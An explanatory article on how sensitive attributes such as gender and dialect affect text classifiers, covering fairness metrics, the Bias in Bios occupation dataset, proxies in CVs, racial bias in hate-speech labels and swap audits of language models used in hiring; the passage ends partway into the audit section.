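# Sensitive attributes in text classifiers and the accuracy cost of reducing bias

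## Text classifiers, sensitive attributes and measures of fairness

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, websites use them to flag abusive comments, and recruiters can use them to tell from an online biography whether someone is a surgeon or a nurse. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and in those examples the label is often correlated with gender, race, religion or age. A classifier may therefore treat women's biographies differently from men's, even if its developers didn't intend it to. Researchers have proposed many remedies, and anyone choosing among them needs to know how much each one reduces bias and how much it lowers accuracy. The answers depend heavily on how one defines and measures bias.

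### From words to a prediction

The simplest classifiers work from word counts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a textbook chapter, set out the standard method. Every word, or any other property of the text, is a feature $x_j$ with its own weight $w_j$. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

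$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$$

A positive weight counts as evidence for the category and a negative weight as evidence against it. With the usual threshold, the classifier assigns the text to the category when $\hat{y}$ exceeds 0.5. When there are more than two categories, each has its own set of weights, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities that add up to one.

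Word counts treat "surgeon" and "surgical" as unrelated. Word embeddings reduce this problem by representing each word as a list of numbers, computed beforehand from a large body of text, so that words with similar uses have similar lists. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) averaged the embeddings of all the words in a biography and fed the average to a logistic regression. They also trained a neural network on embeddings after deleting "she" from every biography. The network still gave "she" a great deal of attention when it later appeared in the input, which they attributed to what embeddings carry over between similar words.

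An embedding gives "patient" the same numbers in "a patient teacher" and "a patient with diabetes". A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, computes new numbers for each word from the words around it. BERT, the best-known transformer for classification, has about 100 million adjustable parameters and produces 768 numbers per word (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*). Its developers first trained it to guess missing words in ordinary text. To build a classifier, engineers add a small network on top and continue the training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Before a model predicts a label, it turns the text into a list of numbers called the text's representation.

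A large language model can also classify text without a labelled training set. The user writes a prompt that describes the categories and asks the model to choose one. A prompt with worked examples is usually called "few-shot" and one without is called "zero-shot", as in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026). In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models equalled or beat a fine-tuned BERT-type model at judging sentiment, but most did worse than it at recognising genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines. Prompting does not remove bias, because the model has already absorbed associations from the web text it was trained on. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) give this as their reason for auditing language models that grade call-centre staff in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based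 Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*.

### Why training rewards words that reveal gender or race

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the correct labels. For logistic regression the loss on one text with correct label $y$ (1 or 0) is $-[y \log \hat{y} + (1-y)\log(1-\hat{y})]$. As Jurafsky and Martin show, reducing it leads to a very simple rule for changing a weight after each example, in which $\eta$ is a small step size:

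$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta\,(\hat{y} - y)\,x_j$$

The change in a word's weight depends only on the error and on whether the word is present. In an invented training set of 100 biographies of surgeons and 100 of other people, "he" appears in 85 of the surgeons' biographies and 50 of the others. All weights start at zero, so every first prediction is 0.5. Each surgeon's biography containing "he" raises the word's weight by half a step, and each of the other biographies containing it lowers the weight by half a step. There are 35 more increases than decreases, so the weight rises. "Scalpel" gains its weight in the same way. The rule cannot distinguish a word that describes the work from one that merely accompanied it in this collection.

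More complex classifiers share this property because their training also minimises average loss. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) identifies this as the central weakness of the standard method, which uses every correlation in the training data and whose performance collapses when one of them does not hold in new data.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute | A characteristic such as gender, race or age that should not affect the decision | An applicant's age is a sensitive attribute when a classifier shortlists CVs. |
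| Spurious correlation | A link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not a reason for the label | Few software engineers in the training data mention softball, so the classifier counts the word against anyone who does. |
| Explicit indicator | A word that states the attribute directly, such as a first name, a pronoun or "Mrs" | "**Mrs** Brandt teaches chemistry." |
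| Proxy | A word or phrase that reveals the attribute without stating it | "The candidate studied physics at a **women's college**." |
| Identity term | A word that names a social group | "My brother is **gay** and runs a bakery." |

The softball example comes from Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, who contrast it with coding experience, a perfectly good reason to predict "software engineer". Statistics alone cannot draw that line. *UNMASK* (2026) defines a spurious correlation formally as a label $y$ and an attribute value $a$ for which

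$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$$

in the training data, but the same inequality holds for coding and software engineering. Someone has to judge which features are reasons. *UNMASK* also makes a useful separation between the correlations that exist in the data and the smaller set that a trained model relies on. In the surgeon example, a classifier with plenty of other evidence makes few errors, its weights soon stop moving, and "he" may end up mattering little.

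Explicit indicators are easy to remove. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each subject's first name and eleven other words, including "he", "she" and "ms", which they call scrubbing. Proxies are harder to remove because no complete list of them exists. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, searched for them in Wikipedia biographies by dividing a word's frequency in texts about one gender by its overall frequency, and found many words that no dictionary would mark as gendered. Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, observe that people may disagree about whether such a word should count as gender information, again using softball as the example.

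### Whose attribute it is

When a woman posts a comment about a male politician's remarks on Muslims, her gender, the politician's gender and the religion of the group discussed are all sensitive attributes, and a classifier may respond to any of them. In occupation classification, the concern is bias about the person the text describes. In comment moderation, it is often bias about the group the text mentions, since a harmless sentence containing "gay" or "Muslim" may receive a high toxicity score whoever wrote it. Bias about the author can arise even in a text that mentions no group, because the classifier responds to style, such as spelling and grammar typical of a dialect.

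Dinan and colleagues split gender in a similar way, into the gender of the speaker, the person spoken to and the person spoken about. Their experiments suggest that these signals differ. A model they trained to recognise the speaker's gender was right 78% of the time on speakers and 47% of the time on people spoken about. A fairness test therefore needs attribute labels for the right person. De-Arteaga and colleagues took gender from the pronouns in biographies, so their labels describe the subjects, but they could not be sure that the subjects had also written the texts.

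### Measures computed from decisions

Imagine a classifier that picks out software engineers from 200 biographies, half of them men's and half women's. The figures are invented.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Engineers found (true positives) | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Engineers missed (false negatives) | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Others wrongly marked as engineers (false positives) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
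| Others correctly left out (true negatives) | 36 | 76 | 112 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% | 82.5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% | 6.7% |
| Share marked as engineers | 58% | 16% | 37% |

$Y$ is the true label, $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $A$ is the sensitive attribute, with groups $a$ and $b$. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, $P(\hat{Y}=Y)$, here 178 out of 200, or 89%. It is almost equal for men and women, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would see little wrong.

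Demographic parity requires that each group receive the positive prediction equally often:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

The classifier labels 58% of the men and 16% of the women as positive, a gap of 42 percentage points. Much of this gap comes from the base rates, the shares of each group whose true label is positive, which are 60% for men and 20% for women. A classifier that made no mistakes would still have a gap of 40 points.

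Equal opportunity sets the base rates aside and compares only people who are in fact engineers. It requires equal true positive rates (TPR):

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

The classifier recognises 54 of 60 male engineers and 12 of 20 female ones, so the TPR gap is 30 points. A female engineer is four times as likely as a male one to be missed. Equalized odds also requires the false positive rate, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A)$, to be equal across groups, and here it differs by 5 points. A perfect classifier satisfies both criteria, so they seem more compatible with accuracy than demographic parity does. However, both depend on the labels being correct. If past discrimination shaped who is labelled an engineer, or if annotators misjudged some groups' comments, equal opportunity preserves the error. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *fairlib*, a software library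 for fairness experiments, list a further criterion, which requires positive predictions to be correct equally often for every group. The invented classifier fails that as well, since 93% of the men it labels as engineers are engineers, compared with 75% of the women.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group $g$ fares worst:

$$\min_g P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid G=g)$$

Worst-group accuracy is 88% when the groups are men and women. Many researchers define the groups by attribute and label together, which makes female engineers the worst group, at 60%. The same classifier can look excellent or poor on this measure, depending on how finely one divides the data.

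Classifiers with many categories have a TPR gap for each. To get one figure for a set $C$ of occupations, Romanov and colleagues take the root mean square:

$$\text{Gap}^{\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \left(\text{TPR}_{a,c} - \text{TPR}_{b,c}\right)^2}$$

Squaring the gaps stops one in favour of women among nurses from cancelling one in favour of men among surgeons. It also gives large gaps more influence, which is why it was chosen. If four occupations each have a gap of 5 points, the average and the root mean square are both 5. If three have no gap and the fourth has a gap of 20 points, the average is still 5, but the root mean square is 10.

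A classifier with a small TPR gap can still use gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their network attended to the word "women" even in occupations with almost no gap. One way to detect gender information in a representation is to measure leakage, which is how well a separately trained classifier can recover the attribute from it. Erasure methods change the representation until the separate classifier can no longer do this.

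### Flip rate

Unlike group measures, which compare averages, the flip rate is measured on individual texts. An auditor changes only the words that signal the attribute, turning $x_i$ into $x_i'$, and counts how often the prediction changes.

$$\text{Flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i')\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise. For attributes with more than two values, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues average over all pairs of values. They also use the mean absolute score difference, which is the average size of the change in the model's numerical scores. The flip rate can be calculated without correct labels and can reveal problems that accuracy does not show. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four language models reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless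 texts) of at least 95% on a standard test of hate speech detection. But swapping only the identity term changed their classification of 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful sentence templates.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that swapping "she" for "he" shows what the classifier would predict for the same biography with male pronouns, but not what it would predict if the subject had been a man, because he might have written a different biography. The swap also leaves proxies for gender in place, so a classifier that relies on them can have a flip rate near zero.

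The flip rate can also overstate bias. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that a language model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left gender unchanged, 14.1% of the answers changed. The model was unstable in general, and the swap was not evidence that it was especially sensitive to gender. They recommend comparing every swap with paraphrases that alter about as many words. They also advise against relying on flips alone, because a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real change but does not flip the answer. With these precautions, they still found a small gender bias in predictions of occupation from biographies.

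### Measures computed from scores

Many classifiers return a score and let the user choose the threshold, and a TPR gap at one threshold may disappear at another. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes five measures that need no threshold. They start from the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen negative text scores lower than a randomly chosen positive one. Perfect ordering gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

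Let $s_g^+$ and $s_g^-$ be the scores of random toxic and harmless comments that mention group $g$, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ the scores of random toxic and harmless comments from the rest of the data, the background. Three of the measures are AUCs:

$$\text{Subgroup AUC} = P(s_g^- < s_g^+)$$
$$\text{BPSN AUC} = P(s_g^- < s^+)$$
$$\text{BNSP AUC} = P(s^- < s_g^+)$$

A low subgroup AUC means the classifier distinguishes poorly between toxic and harmless comments about the group. A low BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") AUC means harmless comments about the group often score higher than toxic comments about other things, which leads to false positives. A low BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive") AUC means toxic comments about the group often score lower than harmless comments about other things, which leads to false negatives.

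The remaining two, the average equality gaps (AEG), compare like with like:

$$\text{Positive AEG} = \tfrac{1}{2} - P(s^+ > s_g^+), \qquad \text{Negative AEG} = \tfrac{1}{2} - P(s^- > s_g^-)$$

Both measures range from −0.5 to 0.5. A positive value means that comments about the group tend to receive higher scores than background comments with the same true label, and zero means that neither set tends to score higher.

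Borkan and colleagues used simple artificial sentences to test an early version of the toxicity classifier in Perspective, a public comment-scoring service. For sentences containing "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 and the BNSP AUC was 1.0, so the classifier separated toxic from harmless sentences with the word very well. The BPSN AUC was only 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. After the developers tried to reduce the bias, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 in a later version, but the negative AEG fell only from 0.50 to 0.45. Harmless sentences with the word now mostly scored lower than toxic sentences without it, but still higher than other harmless sentences. All five measures can miss a difference between groups when one group's scores vary more widely around the same average without overlapping the other class.

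### Trade-off curves

Most remedies have an adjustable strength, and at zero strength the result is the ordinary classifier. A trade-off curve plots accuracy against a measure of fairness or leakage as the strength varies. In the invented example, suppose the recruiter lowers the score threshold for women's biographies. At a slightly lower threshold, the classifier finds 15 of the 20 female engineers, with 7 false positives. The TPR gap halves to 15 points and accuracy stays at 89%. At a still lower threshold, it finds 18, with 12 false positives. The gap closes and accuracy falls to 88%. The original setting is worse than the slightly lower threshold, which has the same accuracy and a smaller gap. A setting is called Pareto optimal if no other setting does better on one measure without doing worse on the other, and these are the settings worth comparing.

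The shape of the curve depends on which fairness measure it plots. To reach demographic parity the same way, the recruiter would have to mark 58 women as engineers when only 20 are, and overall accuracy could not exceed 76%.

Researchers can compare two methods of reducing bias by setting a minimum for either accuracy or fairness and comparing the other. Shen and colleagues do this on occupation data for INLP, which removes the attribute from the representation, and FairSCL, which changes the training objective. They measure fairness by equal opportunity, with higher scores being fairer. If accuracy must be at least 0.70, INLP reaches a fairness of about 0.95 and FairSCL about 0.89. If fairness must be at least 0.96, FairSCL keeps an accuracy of about 0.53 and INLP about 0.49. Because the two accuracy-fairness curves cross, a paper that reported a single point for each method could have found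 either one better. Some papers reduce the curve to one number, the distance from a point to the ideal point where accuracy and fairness are both at the highest level achievable on the dataset. This makes methods easy to rank, but it assumes that a point of accuracy is worth the same as a point of fairness, and their relative importance might be quite different for a hospital than for a comment section.

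## Measurements of how gender, identity terms and dialect enter classifiers

Researchers have tested many remedies for gender bias on the same dataset, Bias in Bios. De-Arteaga and colleagues built it to measure how much an occupation classifier's errors depend on gender, and to test whether deleting explicit gender indicators solves the problem.

### The biographies and the classifiers

The team searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with two capitalised words followed by "is a" and an occupation from an official US list. They processed sixteen snapshots from 2014 to 2018, merged variants such as "economics professor" into one category, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. After they removed duplicates, 397,340 biographies remained. Professors had the most (118,400) and rappers the fewest (1,406). The median biography is about 72 words long.

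The opening sentence supplies the label, and the classifier receives only the text that follows. One made-up example begins "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and the classifier must predict "nurse" from her degree and her experience with weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three types of classifier on 65% of the biographies and tested them on another 25%. The first type records which words occur in a biography and weighs them with a logistic regression for each occupation. The second does the same with the average of the words' embeddings. The third is a recurrent neural network, which reads the text in both directions and computes a list of numbers $h_t$ for the word at each position $t$. It combines these lists into one representation,

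$$x = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

where the attention weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and add up to one. The team trained each type twice, once on the full text and once on scrubbed text.

### How a TPR gap compounds an imbalance

With the full text, the word-count classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it recognised.

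Bayes' rule shows that something similar happens whenever the smaller group has the lower true positive rate. Let $\pi$ be the share of occupation $y$ that belongs to group $a$, with everyone else in group $b$. Among the people whom the classifier correctly places in the occupation, the share of group $a$ is

$$P(A=a \mid \hat{Y}=Y=y) = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}_a}{\pi\,\text{TPR}_a + (1-\pi)\,\text{TPR}_b}$$

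The share of group $b$ has the same denominator, with $(1-\pi)\,\text{TPR}_b$ on top. Dividing the first share by the second gives

$$\frac{P(A=a \mid \hat{Y}=Y=y)}{P(A=b \mid \hat{Y}=Y=y)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}_a}{\text{TPR}_b}$$

If $\text{TPR}_a$ is lower than $\text{TPR}_b$, the last fraction is below 1 and group $a$'s share falls below $\pi$. If group $a$ was already in the minority, the imbalance grows, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call compounding. For surgeons, the ratio of women to men starts at 0.146/0.854, or 0.171. Multiplying it by 0.545/0.71 gives 0.131, so women's share falls from 14.6% to 11.6%.

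This is arithmetic, so it holds for any classifier, whatever caused the gap. It covers only people the classifier classifies correctly. A recruiter's list of surgeons would also include some non-surgeons, whose gender mix could offset the effect or add to it.

Surgeons are typical of the 28 occupations, across which the TPR gap in women's favour rises with the share of women, with a correlation of 0.85 for the word-count classifier. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) reports that a language model classifying the same biographies has a higher TPR when the perceived gender of the first name fits the occupation's stereotype.

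If the recognised surgeons went through a second round with the same two rates, women's share would drop further, to about 9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds, letting the gap between the rates widen as women's share fell, as it does across occupations, and the imbalances kept growing. Few real careers pass through ten similar classifiers in a row, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism but is a poor forecast. The team also draws on an argument from political philosophy that one should not add to past injustice by harming people on the basis of its results. Whether this applies to surgery depends on why so few surgeons are women, which the biographies cannot show.

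### Swapping and deleting the explicit indicators

To see how much the explicit gender indicators affect the classifier, the team removed first names from the test biographies, swapped the gendered pronouns and titles, and compared the new predictions with the original ones.

| Classifier | Predictions changed by the swap | Correlation of gap with share of women, full text | The same, scrubbed text | Accuracy in predicting gender from scrubbed text |
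|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 65.5% |
| Averaged embeddings | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 | not reported |
| Recurrent network | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 | 68.2% |

Many of the changes fit stereotypes. The word-count classifier recognised some people's occupations only after the swap. It had originally labelled 14.7% of the female rappers in this group as models, 8.5% of the female pastors as teachers, and 7.1% of the male paralegals as attorneys. Since the rest of the text stayed the same, the test shows that the edits caused the changes, but it covers only a few words and one classifier. The test also removes names as well as swapping pronouns, so the missing name may have caused some of the changes.

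Scrubbing left the accuracy of all three types of classifier roughly the same and shrank the TPR gaps, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe as a case with little trade-off between fairness and performance. However, large gaps remained in some occupations, and the gaps still followed the gender balance, with correlations above 0.7. A correlation measures how regularly the gaps follow the balance, not how large they are, so halving every gap would leave it unchanged.

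The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. The team took 1,000 men's and 1,000 women's biographies from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation did not predict gender. They scrubbed the texts and trained new classifiers to predict the subject's gender. These classifiers were right about two times in three, compared with half the time for guessing. The team also plotted each word's correlation with gender and concluded that deleting all the gendered words was not feasible.

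### Proxies that survive deletion

De-Arteaga and colleagues used attention weights to find which words still revealed gender. In the recurrent network that predicted gender, "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" received the most total attention. The team then compared the weights in networks that predicted occupation. The network trained on scrubbed text gave "women" more weight in every occupation than the network trained on full text did. "Wife" and "husband" showed a smaller shift. The team concluded that the occupation network uses proxies for gender when it has no pronouns.

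This evidence is suggestive at best. The weights in each text add up to one, so deleting the pronouns shifts their weight to the remaining words, and "women" can gain weight even if the network doesn't particularly rely on it. A large weight also doesn't show which occupation the word counts towards, if any. Attention weights are an unreliable guide to whether a biography classifier uses gender words, according to *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019). A more direct test would delete "women" from the scrubbed biographies and count how many predictions change.

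Real CVs reveal gender even more clearly. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) studied 709,000 applications to eight US IT firms, with the applicants' self-reported gender. It paired each man's CV with a woman's that had similar experience, qualifications and skills, so that a classifier could not rely on the type of job to infer gender. On the 348,000 paired CVs, a word-count model predicted gender with an AUC of 0.85. Removing names and contact details lowered this to 0.78, and removing words such as "waitress" lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies as well made no difference. A transformer given the same reduced texts reached 0.82.

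The most predictive words included "eagle", "scout" and "forklift" for men, and "ballet", "receptionist" and "wellesley", the name of a women's college, for women. Parasurama and Sedoc deleted such words in order of importance. The AUC was still 0.78 after 1,000 deletions and 0.72 after 10,000, and fell close to chance, at 0.54, only after 40,000. They did not retrain the transformer as they deleted words, so a retrained model might have predicted gender more accurately from the remaining text. Deletion down to an AUC of about 0.7 did not reduce the performance of a separate model that predicted which applicants would get a callback, but further deletion did.

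In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) found that current language models can infer gender from CVs without names. They added spoken languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to otherwise identical CVs for jobs in Singapore. Across the models they tested, the F1 score for gender, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. One model's score rose from 0.47 when given only the languages to 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. But Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, such as baking for women and building computers for men. In the real CVs studied by Parasurama and Sedoc, hobbies added nothing to what the other words revealed, so the Singapore scores probably overstate how much an ordinary list of interests reveals.

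A language model can also introduce proxies. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had several models write German CVs from 30 anonymous profiles, each under 40 different names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles, for example by changing "Beraterin" (a female consultant) to "Berater". Simple classifiers could still reliably predict whether the model had written for a man's or a woman's name, using small differences in how often the models chose particular formally neutral synonyms. Every profile had appeared under both men's and women's names, so differences in experience or skill cannot explain the result. Removing these proxies would lose no information about the applicant's work.

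### When a gendered word carries real information

In texts that people write about themselves, gendered words and real differences in work are much harder to separate. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the gaps that remained after scrubbing may arise because men and women present themselves differently or have different specialisms within an occupation. If female surgeons worked more often than male surgeons in fields whose vocabulary overlaps with that of physicians, a classifier that made no use of gender would still miss a larger share of them. Deleting the vocabulary of those fields would remove a clue to gender, but also evidence of what these surgeons do.

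The biographies have no labels for specialism, so nobody can compare men and women in the same field to see whether the gap disappears. The classifier might also have learned women's typical vocabulary less well because it saw few female surgeons in training. Any of these causes could produce a TPR gap. The accuracy of 68.2% in predicting gender shows that the information is available to an occupation classifier, but not that the classifier uses it.

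*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes two definitions of spurious correlation that researchers often conflate. Under the first, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because a word's meaning depends on its context. Under the second, a correlation is spurious if it has no direct causal explanation. The causal definition works well in simple cases: "scalpel" appears in surgeons' biographies because of their work, while "husband" may correlate with "nurse" only because most nurses are women. "Obstetrics" is harder to classify if women choose the field more often, since the word then reflects both the doctor's work and her gender.

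*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes the causal view more precise. Roughly, a word is necessary for a label if removing it would change the label, and sufficient if adding it would produce the label. Spurious words have low sufficiency. Sufficiency is a matter of degree because context can alter the effect of almost any word. The test suits film reviews, where the words determine whether the review is positive, better than it suits occupations. Adding "scalpel" to a teacher's biography does not make the teacher a surgeon, even though the word is good evidence that a biography describes one.

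Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, instead used a statistical criterion, counting a word as relevant to an occupation if it was unusually frequent in both women's and men's biographies from that occupation. "Computer" is relevant to software engineers by this standard, although it is slightly more typical of men overall. They then scored how feminine the wording of each woman's scrubbed biography was and compared the score with the classifier's confidence in her true occupation. In male-dominated occupations, women whose wording was closer to men's tended to receive more confident predictions. The association between feminine wording and confidence rose with the share of women in an occupation, with a correlation of 0.80 for word counts, 0.85 for averaged embeddings and 0.46 for BERT.

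Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with a score based only on words irrelevant to the occupation. The correlations fell to 0.52 and 0.60 for the two simpler classifiers and to −0.04 for BERT. The simpler classifiers seem to respond to masculine or feminine wording beyond what the job explains, while BERT shows no such effect. However, relevance is tested separately for men and women, and the test is weakest where their specialisms differ. A surgical term that is common among female surgeons but rare among male ones may fail the test for men and count as irrelevant, even though it describes surgery. Some of the remaining correlation could therefore reflect real differences in work.

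### Labels that penalise a dialect

The biographies have fairly reliable labels, since most people know their own occupation. Abuse detection depends on annotators' judgements, so bias can come from both the choice of comments and the labels. Identity terms introduce bias mainly through the choice of comments. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) explains that some identity terms are over-represented in training data, often in toxic comments, which leads classifiers to confuse mentioning a group with attacking it. With dialect, the labels themselves may be wrong.

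Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 labelled tweets. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (0.35). Both correlations remained when they left out the tweets containing any one term, so no single word was responsible.

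A correlation of this kind could mean that the collected tweets in the dialect really were more offensive. To test whether annotators misjudge them, Sap and colleagues asked three groups of online workers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the likely race of its author. Workers who saw only the tweet judged that it could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings of tweets in African American English, compared with 33.1% for workers who knew the likely dialect and 30.1% for those who knew the likely race. Because the wording of the tweets was the same, part of the original label came from missing context.

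The size of the effect is less certain because the instructions for the second and third groups also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and some workers may have followed this hint. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

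Classifiers learn these judgements. Sap and colleagues trained a neural network on the smaller collection, and it marked 46.3% of the harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the variety typical of white users. Yet it was more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, presumably because annotators had labelled most tweets in that dialect offensive, so a network that often applied the label usually agreed with them. On a separate set of tweets by users who had reported their race, the network was 1.5 times as likely to call African American users' tweets offensive.

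Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, extended the test to five collections, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They trained a word-count classifier on each and applied it to tweets by users whose vocabulary was typical of either Black or white Americans. In 9 of 11 comparisons, the classifiers assigned a negative label such as "hate" or "sexism" significantly more often to the Black-aligned tweets. The largest ratio was 2.65, where a classifier marked 17.3% of Black-aligned and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets as offensive. A classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists still labeled Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

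These figures do not prove the classifiers were wrong, because nobody had labelled the tweets for abuse and the two groups may use offensive words at different rates. Davidson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing only tweets that contained the same swear word or slur. Most differences became smaller, and a few reversed. Among tweets with a common variant of the n-word, one classifier labelled Black-aligned tweets hateful less often than white-aligned ones (57.8% against 64.5%), but offensive more often (41.8% against 34.7%). Among tweets with a common sexist insult, another classifier predicted hate speech 2.7 times as often for the Black-aligned group.

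They also point to how researchers gathered the tweets. Several collections began with a search for suspicious keywords, some of which are common in African American English. The searches brought in many tweets in the dialect, and annotators often marked them as offensive or hateful. Relabelling would correct the annotators' mistakes but leave the sample skewed.

Replacing human annotators with language models doesn't remove the problem either. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 35 short texts in both Standard American and African American English and had 19 models label them. Eighteen models rated the African American English versions as toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 were less likely to rate those versions as professional in tone, by an average of 77 points. Törnberg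 kept the content of each pair the same, so differences in content, the main alternative explanation for Davidson and colleagues' results, can't explain these gaps. However, 35 constructed pairs are a small sample of how people write.

### Writing style as a clue to the author

Even with correct labels, a classifier can learn to treat authors differently if one group wrote more of the positive examples. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Authors Matter* by building training sets with equal numbers of positive and negative tweets and equal numbers from two groups of authors. But in the first group, positive tweets outnumbered negative ones by four to one, and in the second group the proportions were reversed.

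A network trained to distinguish happy from sad tweets made different errors for white and Black authors. It wrongly called 47% of the white authors' sad tweets happy, compared with 23% of the Black authors'. It wrongly called 21% of the white authors' happy tweets sad, compared with 63% of the Black authors'. Similar differences appeared between men and women and between younger and older authors in a task to detect whether a tweet mentions another user. In one illustration, the network labelled an enthusiastic message about visiting a friend's new home as positive when it contained "Yes" and "going", but as negative when it contained "Yup" and "goin".

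Liu and colleagues then checked whether the network was using the same words that identify the author's group. They trained one network for the task and another to predict the group, and estimated how much each word contributed to each network's prediction. With balanced training data, the words most important to the two networks overlapped least, and the gap between the groups in positive predictions was small. Both the overlap and the gap grew as the training data became more unbalanced.

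This is stronger evidence about cause than a correlation in existing data, because Liu and colleagues changed the proportions and observed the result. The direction of the bias also followed the proportions. In a hate speech task, they trained the network on data in which white authors had four hateful tweets for every harmless one. It then flagged 80% of white authors' harmless tweets but only 2% of harmless tweets by other authors. These gaps reflect the four-to-one ratio they chose, and a milder imbalance would produce smaller ones.

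## Audits of language models and of systems in use

Liu and colleagues could trace the bias in their networks because they controlled the training data. Employers who rent a language model, and applicants rejected because of its output, do not control its training data. But anyone who can submit texts to a model can run a swap audit, in which they change only the words that signal a sensitive attribute and compare the outputs.

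### What a swap isolates

Economists developed the method to test employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs under names typical of white or Black Americans and compared the callbacks. A researcher can send an employer only a few such CVs before someone becomes suspicious, but can give a language model as many as the budget allows. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 job postings. It gives each model one pair of CVs per posting to compare Black and white candidates, and two pairs, one for each race, to compare men and women. The result is a callback gap in percentage points:

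$$\Delta_{\text{gender}} = \left[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{male}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{female})\right] \times 100$$

Unlike the flip rate, this gap shows which group the model favors. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, a model calls back only the man 60 times and only the woman 40 times, and treats the two alike in the rest. The flip rate is 10%, but the callback gap is 2 points in favor of men. A model that decides erratically can have a high flip rate and almost no gap, so an auditor needs both numbers.

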